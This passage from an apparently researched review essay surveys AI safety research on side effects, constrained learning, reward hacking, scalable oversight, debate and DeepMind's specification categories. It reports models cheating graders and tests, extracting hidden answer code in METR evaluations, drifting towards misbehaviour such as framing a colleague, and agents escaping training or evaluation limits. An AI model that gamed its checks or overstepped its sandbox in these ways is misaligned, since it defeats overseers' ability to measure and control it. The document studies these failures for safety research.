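Larger worlds also made it harder to say what counts as a side effect. A robot hitting a wall is a clear failure, but as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out, researchers have no similarly clear and general measure of side effects. The benchmark *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward ignores the green patterns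 nearby, and the benchmark measures side effects by how much the agent disturbs them.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended attainable utility preservation from environments with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. Computing values for many random goals was no longer practical, so they used a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network learned to compress what the agent saw while moving at random into one number, which served as the reward for that goal. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

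| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, still world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, random new cells appear | 39% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells at risk | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These results are better than Wainwright and Eckersley, who built SafeLife, had expected. They had suspected that an agent would have to give up some task performance to avoid side effects. But the gains were uneven, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments used for training. The simplest penalty, based on distance from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than the new method in two of the three still worlds, but it also reduced reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, a larger version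 of the sushi problem. As Turner and colleagues increased the penalty weight in the new method, the agent grew more cautious and finally stopped moving, a familiar effect of heavy penalties.

Lindner and colleagues explained why this may be hard to avoid. In a chaotic world, every action leads to a future very different from the one without it, just as moving around alters the weather a little. A penalty on the size of the change therefore applies to everything the agent does. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts again, the penalty may no longer be enough to prevent a disaster. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. To distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane, the measure has to include some idea of which changes people object to.

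That threatens the main attraction of impact measures, that the designer could leave human values out. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suspected that no measure could be both useful and free of values, but thought this mattered little so long as building one was easier than teaching a machine human values in general. One method along those lines infers preferences from the starting state. If a room is full of unbroken vases, people have presumably taken trouble not to break them. The contributor's standard seems right, and on the evidence from SafeLife the measures had met it only in part. SafeLife's designers decided that the green cells matter, whereas nothing in a real office marks which objects are valuable.

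### Learning under a cost limit

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues distinguished the two problems by calling safe exploration a learning problem and side effects a problem of reward design. A robot with a perfect reward function may still put a wet mop in a socket once to learn what happens, while a robot that learned without any accidents may keep breaking vases if its reward ignores them. Attainable utility preservation does little for safe exploration because it shapes the behaviour an agent ends up with, and the agent can still make damaging mistakes in training.

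Amodei and colleagues listed several ways to limit the damage an agent does while exploring. The designer can train it for the worst case instead of the average, let it make its mistakes in a simulator, or start its training from expert demonstrations. The agent can also explore freely where even the worst action does little harm, as a small drone can when it is well above the ground. Another option is to allow any action from which a trusted backup controller could recover, so the drone may dive as long as the controller has time to pull out.

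Constrained reinforcement learning puts such limits into the mathematics. The agent receives a reward $r$ for the task and a separate cost $c$ for dangerous events, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later events and $d$ is the most cost the designer will accept on average. Suppose that a fast policy earns 100 with 10 near-collisions per run, a careful one earns 80 with 2, and a timid one earns 40 with none. With a limit of 2, the careful policy wins. A designer who instead subtracts a fixed penalty for each near-collision has to find the right one by trial. At a penalty of 1 the fast policy wins, at 3 the careful one, and at 25 the timid one. People usually find it easier to say how many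 near-collisions they will tolerate than what each is worth in units of reward. A common way to solve the constrained problem, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty automatically. It raises the penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI, introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark for such methods. Simulated robots have to reach a place, press a button or push a box among obstacles, and the benchmark records reward and safety violations separately. Algorithms that ignored violations earned high rewards but had many violations. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms, which automatically adjust a penalty for violations, kept much closer to the allowed limit. They also did so more reliably than constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method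 that aims to respect the limit at every update. The comparison dates from a period of small networks and simple robots, but it showed that this simpler approach was a strong starting point.

A cost limit works only if someone has listed the costs, a point Krakovna and colleagues made about constraints in 2018. Turner and colleagues added that an agent can obey every safety constraint in training and still settle on a harmful policy if its objective is wrong. The approach still suits robotics and control engineering best, because engineers there can express danger as a number, such as a speed, a temperature or a distance from the ground, which is harder to do for an assistant that handles someone's email. The works that Krakovna and colleagues cited in this tradition include one on a four-rotor drone that learns to follow a target on the ground while always remaining able to reach a safe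 region.

### The same problems in language-model agents

A language-model agent that deletes a company's database while fixing a small bug has caused a side effect in exactly the sense of 2016. If the categories had dissolved completely, work on such agents would owe nothing to the older methods. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, provide a clear counterexample. In their method, a main agent proposes several actions and scores each by its own preferences, and several overseers score the same actions. The overseers may be smaller language models or simple rules. The method then picks the action with the highest value of

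$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $U$ is the main agent's score, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. This is the penalty from attainable utility preservation with the overseers' scores in place of the values of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati cite the older work as their inspiration and name three limits of the original. It requires the agent to compute optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and guarantees nothing about how often harm will happen.

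Overman and Bayati address the last two by adjusting the weight after every action with the rule $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. They take the rule from conformal decision theory, a branch of statistics, but it works much like the self-adjusting penalty of constrained reinforcement learning, so the paper in effect joins the two lines of work that the 2016 list had kept apart. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that tracks ethical violations, they report far fewer violations, at a rate close to the target, with the reward preserved. They also report that weaker overseers could restrain a stronger model set up to misbehave while editing code.

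The old formula still has some of its old difficulties. The guarantee depends on a safe default action, which is the same problem as with the car on the highway. It also covers only the long-run average, and the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable when the agent sends a rude email, but not when it deletes a database that can't be recovered.

Overman and Bayati present this work as scalable oversight, which was a separate problem on the 2016 list. Side effects appear in their paper as a heading in the review of earlier work, but the mathematics serves much the same purpose as it did in that work. The paper shows that the ideas are still used beyond gridworlds, though a single paper cannot show how often people who measure destructive behaviour in agents draw on impact measures.

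Safe exploration has come back in a less mathematical form. OpenAI announced pauses in training in August and September 2026 after its agents had acted outside their limits, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The September case can be read as harm during learning, the 2016 sense of the problem, because the agent was in a training run. The August pause fits this reading less well because it followed an incident in an evaluation. This reading connects the September case to one of the oldest proposals for safe exploration, to let the agent try anything inside a region where the worst outcome is tolerable. A closed-off computer used for training is such a region as long as its limits hold.

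## Why did reward hacking and scalable oversight last as research topics?

AI laboratories still publish work under the names "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", while research on side effects and safe exploration has continued largely under other headings. "Reward hacking" still means roughly what it did in 2016, but "scalable oversight" now usually refers to a different problem from the one on the 2016 list.

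### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues thought that bad reward functions had general causes that research could address, and were not just individual designers' mistakes. They named six of these causes.

The robot that switches off its camera does so because its goal is only partially observed. The designer cares about the office, but the reward depends on what the sensors detect. Complicated systems give an agent more bugs to exploit, just as longer programs contain more errors. Abstract rewards, such as a score for how helpful an answer is, usually depend on a learned model, which may give far too high a score to unusual inputs. The robot that pours away bleach is an example of Goodhart's law.

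In a feedback loop, a measure reinforces itself. If an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, those ads get even more clicks, and a brief early lead can become permanent. The last source, environmental embedding, is that something in the world has to compute the reward. An agent with access to the sensor that counts its score can change the score directly. If the reward comes from a person, the agent has a reason to pressure that person.

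These sources overlap. Amodei and colleagues described feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, and a coding agent that edits the tests meant to check its work could fall under either complicated systems or environmental embedding. The list is more useful for finding weak points in a reward than for counting cases.

### Remedies old and new

The 2016 paper suggested ten remedies. The simplest was careful engineering: testing or formally verifying the parts of the system that compute the reward, and isolating the agent from them. Another was the trip wire, a weakness the designer plants on purpose. An agent with the right aims would leave it alone, so an attempt to exploit it warns the designer, who can then stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, so they saw it mainly as a diagnostic.

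A third remedy was to combine several rewards. Suppose that a camera, a floor sensor and an office worker each score a room from 0 to 1, and that honest cleaning earns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, while covering the camera earns 1, 0.2 and 0.3. Covering the camera wins if only the camera's score counts, but honest cleaning wins by 0.7 to 0.2 if the designer uses the lowest of the three scores. However, a robot that sweeps dirt under a rug may get high scores from all three, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that some bad behaviour would raise every reward together.

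"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed making the reward function an agent. A fixed reward function cannot respond when a system exploits it, but an agent could search for cases where the system claims a high reward and a person would give a low one. This agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks.

Anthropic uses careful engineering against reward hacking. After its models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, it reported renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also added a test that resembles a trip wire, a security exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. This test is run before release rather than continuously. Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, so it does not regard these measures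 as a complete solution.

Some newer remedies change what the training rewards. David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained one of them, MONA, in an interview with Filan (2025) for the podcast AXRP. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an agent's early actions with rewards that arrive later. A coding agent that writes its own tests could therefore learn to write easy ones that its code will pass. Under MONA, the agent's reward for each action depends on whether a person thinks it is a good step, not on later success. Writing easy tests then earns reward only if the person approves of them. Because MONA depends on people who can judge single steps, it is a matter of oversight as well.

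### What a model learns from cheating

In 2016, the worry about reward hacking was mostly that a system would do its task badly. Later experiments tested whether cheating in training also affects how a model behaves elsewhere. In an early controlled study, Anthropic investigated how such cheating could in principle develop into more serious misconduct. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem in the coding environments the company uses to train its own models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design of that study and an attempt to reproduce its result with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute.

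The Anthropic researchers gave models knowledge of particular cheats, either in their instructions or by training them on invented documents that described the cheats. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks where those cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, a pattern called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not check whether the result was general because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights or all the details of its training.

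Golechha and colleagues used two models from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They modified programming problems so that three cheats would earn full marks, including one that ends the program before the tests can fail it. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the models had been trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the cheats, and the instructions did not mention the cheats. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat in that version.

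The wider effect was much less consistent. The researchers averaged each model's rate of misbehaviour over six tests. One run of the smallest Olmo model averaged 12.8%, but almost all of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Its rate on every other test was 5.5% or lower. The run's results were also hard to distinguish from those of a comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat, because that model had drifted towards misbehaviour too. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the rate before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from cheating itself. The experiments give good evidence that models learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, and weaker evidence on how far this leads to other misbehaviour.

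A model can also cheat without seeking reward in general. It may have learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished this from reward-seeking, which they defined as adjusting behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

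To measure the tendency, the researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite content. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

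where $G$ and $D$ stand for the preferences of the grader and the developer, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy uses style $f$. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The contrast matters because a single copy that adopted the grader's style might simply have inferred that users like it too.

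Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of a model from one training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, while the differences between users, developers and an invented EU law stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty in tests also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. To check the method, they measured a GPT-OSS model that another group had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They observed the growth in only one training run, which does not establish how common the pattern is.

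### One model, three scores

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

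METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and its estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs with cheating.

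| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody has tested. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

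METR still judged that the model was not far beyond others on software and research tasks, but based this on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also noted that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Scalable oversight with few labels

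In 2016, Amodei and colleagues framed scalable oversight as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a few of its attempts. Suppose a robot cleans an office 1,000 times and its owner carefully inspects 50 of the results. If the robot learned only from those 50, it would learn very slowly. The research problem is to use the other 950 attempts as well, so that the robot learns almost as fast as if the owner had inspected every one.

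One approach is to train a model to predict the missing rewards. If $L$ is the set of inspected attempts, $\tau_i$ a record of what happened in attempt $i$, and $r_i$ the owner's verdict, then in its simplest form the reward model is the function $\hat r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in L} \big(r_i - \hat r(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

The robot then trains on $r_i$ where it has an inspection and on the prediction $\hat r(\tau_i)$ everywhere else. It might learn that a worker's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the full inspection well, and that visible dirt is easier to check but less accurate. Amodei and colleagues hoped that such training would also encourage openness, because sweeping dirt under the rug would break the link between these signals and the inspection, which the robot needs in order to learn.

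Developers now widely use reinforcement learning from human feedback to refine language models, and it follows much the same pattern. People rate some answers, a reward model learns from the ratings, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. This largely made the 2016 idea a routine part of training. But the language model can exploit the learned reward, so this solution to scalable oversight also became a common source of reward hacking.

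The approach assumes that someone can tell good work from bad if they spend enough time on it. That is true of an office worker inspecting a room, but a reviewer who cannot follow a long mathematical proof will not judge it correctly even with more time, so extra inspections don't help. Most researchers now use "scalable oversight" to mean this second problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for aligning models that are smarter than people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a definition that covers both problems, referring to supervision that is scarce, limited or less capable than the system it supervises.

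Researchers needed a way to study the new problem before such systems existed. Cotra proposed one, called "sandwiching", in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022. The researcher picks a model that knows more about a subject than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get expert-quality answers with the model's help, and the researcher compares their answers with the experts' own. This comparison will not be possible once models know more than the experts.

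### Critiques and debate

In AI-assisted evaluation, one model produces an answer and a second model (or another copy of the first) writes a critique of it. The supervisor checks the critique against the answer before giving a score. This lets the supervisor examine a particular claim, such as an error on a certain line, instead of searching the whole answer. In the studies that Elasky and colleagues review, such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but the critiques also included flaws that were not there.

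In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems are trained to win an argument for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. Its proponents hope that each system can expose the other's false claims, which would make honest argument the better strategy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, put this into practice at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) They trained a single model to play two roles:

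1. As "Alice", the model receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. As "Bob", it reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A smaller, weaker model reads both texts and decides whether Alice's answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. With six votes out of eight, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
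5. Training updates the shared model from both roles, while the judge never changes.

The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of the debate training and used them only to measure results. In the comparison run, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, which is directly measurable reward hacking. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

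The gain in peak accuracy was small, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues reasonably considered the stability more important, since a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

Debate also needed protection from reward hacking. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They also report a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, with a smaller model and easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic misled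 the judge with spurious objections.

Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic helps a judge without any training. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, judges gave better verdicts after a debate than after hearing only from the model that had produced the answer, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors and the judges tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The researchers describe the idea that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings.

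*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people gain more from debate than weak models do. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

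The human result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The study had 507 participants, but spread over five experiments. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own significance test gives p = 1.0 for that rise, so it provides no statistical support. In a different experiment, the accuracy of weighted group votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result.

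That last experiment is closer to the 2016 idea of multiple rewards than the eight votes in the DeepMind study are. Taking eight votes from the same model reduces random variation but not the model's bias toward long texts, whereas different people are less likely to make the same mistake. However, none of the group methods that Carro and colleagues tried significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

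### Three explanations

One explanation for why both topics lasted is that the problems grew as AI systems advanced. Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments became more complex. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes cheats with several steps, some by publicly released models. Results from METR and the o3 training run also fit this prediction. Model size alone doesn't explain the trend, since the largest model that Golechha and colleagues tested showed little wider misbehaviour, though OpenAI had already refined it before they began. The growth of the problems also can't explain why these two names lasted when others did not. Side effects became more serious too once agents could delete databases, yet much of the work on them moved to other headings.

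Ease of measurement explains more of the difference. Researchers can detect reward hacking wherever they have a reliable answer to compare with the reward, and such answers are easy to get in coding and mathematics. Researchers studying side effects had to decide which changes to the world mattered before they could count any. Developers also have a commercial reason to work on reward hacking, because it spoils training runs. The 2021 scheme also kept the problem, listing it under alignment as "proxy gaming".

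This explanation works less well for scalable oversight. Anthropic contrasts alignment failures that have an objective benchmark with tasks that are hard to supervise, and gives scalable oversight as an example of the latter. The debate experiments can report accuracy only because they use questions with known answers, which are the questions where a supervisor needs the least help. Kenton and colleagues note that a developer who had such answers would simply train on them. Their result is good evidence about debate on mathematics problems, but it gives only a reason to hope that debate would work on research plans or long reports, which have no answer key.

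Scalable oversight seems to have lasted mainly because its name came to cover more problems. Carro and colleagues define it as supervising systems more intelligent than humans and cite the 2016 paper for that definition, although the paper was about rewards that are too expensive to check often. In both versions, the designer lacks a trustworthy reward for most of the training, because of cost in 2016 and because of the supervisor's limited ability now. But the name is now broad enough to include the side-effect penalty that Overman and Bayati adapted for language-model agents. A count of papers on scalable oversight since 2016 therefore combines work on at least two problems, and developers have turned much of the original one into standard practice.

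## What do specification, robustness and assurance separate?

DeepMind's three categories began as two. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented tiny simulated worlds for testing reinforcement-learning agents and sorted the problems in them into specification and robustness. In September 2018, Ortega, who had worked on that paper, and Maini published a blog post that kept both categories and added assurance. The 2017 version is still the easiest to apply because it comes with a formal test.

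### A score the agent cannot see

The worlds are grids of at most ten by ten squares. The agent moves one square at a time for up to 100 steps, usually loses a point per step, and in several worlds earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. These visible points make up the reward function, $R$. The researchers also wrote a performance function, $R^*$, which measures what they really wanted and which the agent never observes. Comparing the two functions settles where a problem belongs:

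$$R^* = R \ \Rightarrow\ \text{robustness}, \qquad R^* \neq R \ \Rightarrow\ \text{specification}.$$

In one world, the agent waters tomato plants and earns a point for each plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes them all look watered. If only three of ten plants are wet, the agent under the bucket earns a reward of 10, while the performance function $R^*$ gives 3, so this is a specification problem. In another world, the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge that moves by one square after training. The reward and performance functions penalize a fall equally, so the reward is correct but the agent can fail to earn it when the bridge moves, which makes this a robustness problem.

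The line between specification and robustness falls almost exactly where Amodei and colleagues drew it in 2016, between wrong objectives and trouble in learning. Leike and colleagues classed side effects and reward hacking as specification problems, and safe exploration and distributional shift as robustness problems. They left out scalable oversight, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions) and formal verification. They said they had found these harder to build as gridworlds but did not think them unimportant.

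The paper has nine worlds for eight problems, because reward hacking, which it calls reward gaming, has two. The researchers trained A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time.

| Problem | The world | What the designer wants | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specification* | | | |
| Safe interruptibility | A square in a corridor stops the agent half the time, and a button disables the mechanism | Leave the button alone | A2C pressed it, Rainbow did not |
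| Side effects | A box blocks the short route | Push the box where someone can still move it back | Both ignored whether the push was reversible |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present | Take the long way regardless | Both took the shortcut when it was free |
| Reward gaming | A boat earns 3 points for each arrow it crosses clockwise | Sail laps | Both went back and forth over an arrow |
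| Reward gaming | Tomato plants and a bucket | Water the plants | Both used the bucket |
| *Robustness* | | | |
| Self-modification | A flask of whisky is worth 5 points and makes the agent move mostly at random | Walk past the flask | Rainbow drank it, and a variant of Rainbow did not |
| Distributional shift | The bridge over the lava moves after training | Cross safely | Both failed, with average scores of −78.5 (A2C) and −72.5 (Rainbow) |
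| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance hides a reward in one of two boxes | Adapt to each | A2C came close to the best possible result, Rainbow did badly against the enemy |
| Safe exploration | An island, where water destroys the robot | Reach the goal without ever getting wet, even in training | Both found the way after stepping into the water more than 100 times |

Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results favour the agents. Even so, in the specification environments A2C and Rainbow maximised the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden one. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to infer an unstated goal.

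The whisky result arises because Rainbow estimates the value of the best possible behaviour, even when the agent can't follow it. After drinking, the best behaviour is still to walk straight to the gold, so Rainbow values the flask as though it will walk straight. The variant learns from what it actually does, so its estimates take the stagger into account. But Rainbow's method also means it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions in the corridor, because its estimates ignore having been stopped. The same property of a learning algorithm therefore helped with a specification problem and hurt with a robustness problem.

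The specification worlds could be called unfair because they grade the agent on a score it never sees. Leike and colleagues replied that designers routinely put real systems in this position, and that their own aim was agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" suggested that safety research should give specification higher priority than robustness. A more robust agent collects more reward, so any agent has an incentive to overcome its robustness problems, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no reason to correct the fault. This argument holds only if the agent encounters the problem while it is still learning. In the paper's lava world, the researchers tested agents on a bridge they had never seen, and nothing in training had rewarded them for preparing for it.

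### Three specifications

The hidden score, $R^*$, exists only because the researchers wrote it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that outside the laboratory $R^*$ is implicit in what the designer wants, and neither the designer nor the agent can look it up. Ortega and Maini's post replaced the two functions with three descriptions of a system's purpose.

The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants, which nobody writes down. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behavior. Side effects typically come from a gap between the ideal and design specifications, as when the designer forgets to penalize the system for breaking a vase. Problems that emerge once the system runs, such as an agent tampering with the machinery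 that computes its reward, come from a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

In the 2018 post, robustness covers both avoiding problems in advance and recovering from them afterwards. Assurance consists of monitoring, which means inspecting a system to understand and predict what it does, and enforcement, which means having the means to restrict or stop it.

Alexander (2018), an engineer at the University of York, soon pointed out that the central idea was not new. In *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list that November, he wrote that a gap between the revealed and ideal specifications is "not a problem restricted to machine learning, or even to software". He added that machine learning only provides new ways to produce such a gap.

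### A robot and a mug

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the three specifications with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that the mug arrives in reasonable time and nothing breaks. The design specification is a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. With some invented numbers, the same robot can illustrate every part of the 2018 scheme.

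Suppose a robot's designer gives it 10 points for putting a mug in the right place, takes away 1 point per second, and takes away 5 if its arm comes too close to another object. Carrying the mug carefully takes six seconds and earns 4 points. Tossing it takes two seconds and earns 8, so the robot learns to toss, and the mug lands in the right place with a chipped rim. This is a failure of specification because the scoring formula leaves out breakage, and more training on the same formula won't fix it.

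The designer now takes away 20 points for any damage. A toss that chips the mug scores −12 and the careful method still scores 4, so the robot carries the mug. Then somebody hands it a wet one. Every mug in training was dry, so the robot's usual grip is too loose and the mug falls. The formula correctly gives this outcome a low score, but the robot never encountered it in training and so couldn't learn from it. This time the failure is one of robustness, and the remedy is to train with wet mugs or to teach the robot to grip harder whenever it is unsure.

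Assurance would have helped with both accidents. An engineer reading a log of the arm's speed and grip would have seen the tossing, and the mug slipping before it fell. A hard limit on the arm's speed would have prevented the toss even under the original formula. A stop button lets a bystander intervene in a situation nobody thought of.

This shows why assurance is a different kind of category from the other two. Specification and robustness divide failures by their source, and the test assigns each gridworld problem to exactly one of them. Assurance is a set of checks on both kinds of failure, and the lack of a check, such as a missing log, doesn't itself make the robot break a mug. The checks can also fail in either way. A speed limit that the engineers set too high is badly specified, and a grip sensor that misreads a wet surface isn't robust.

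Even so, the extra category covered part of what the 2016 list left out. The neglect by Uber's managers is closest to a failure of monitoring, though Ortega and Maini were thinking more of technical methods than of management.

An agent's off switch is hard to classify. In 2017 it counted as a specification problem, because the reward gave the agent a reason to press the button that disabled interruptions. After 2018 it became an example of assurance. Both classifications are reasonable, because installing the switch is enforcement, which falls under assurance, while designing the agent's incentives so that it leaves the switch alone is specification.

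### Where the lines blur

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) applies the same categories to a robot vacuum cleaner. In its example of a specification problem, the robot punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again, much like the vacuum cleaner that Russell and colleagues had imagined. In its example of a robustness problem, the robot breaks a vase because it never met one in training and doesn't know that it is fragile. But the reward counts only dirt, and the designer also cares about the vase, so under the 2017 test the broken vase is a specification problem, the category where Leike and colleagues put side effects. Ecoffet and colleagues had some reason to call it a robustness problem, since a robot that had met vases before might have known what a collision does. That knowledge might not have saved the vase, though, because the reward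 would still have ignored it.

The three-specification picture adds to this problem. In the lava world, the agent behaves wrongly even though its design is right. Ortega and Maini counted this gap between the design and revealed specifications as a specification problem, but it is also a textbook robustness problem. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether an agent fell into the lava because it was clumsy or because it was pursuing some other objective.

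Later research on goal misgeneralisation made this objection more serious. DeepMind (2022) used the term for a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which can happen "even when the AI system is trained with a correct specification". In its example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it just as competently. Under the 2017 test this is a robustness problem, because the reward was correct. Yet the agent had become worse only at choosing what to pursue, which sounds much more like a specification problem. The argument that robustness problems correct themselves also fails here, because following the partner earned full reward in training.

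Hunger helped our ancestors get enough energy, but it leads to obesity where food is plentiful. Ecoffet and colleagues count this as a robustness problem because the drive stayed the same while the environment changed.

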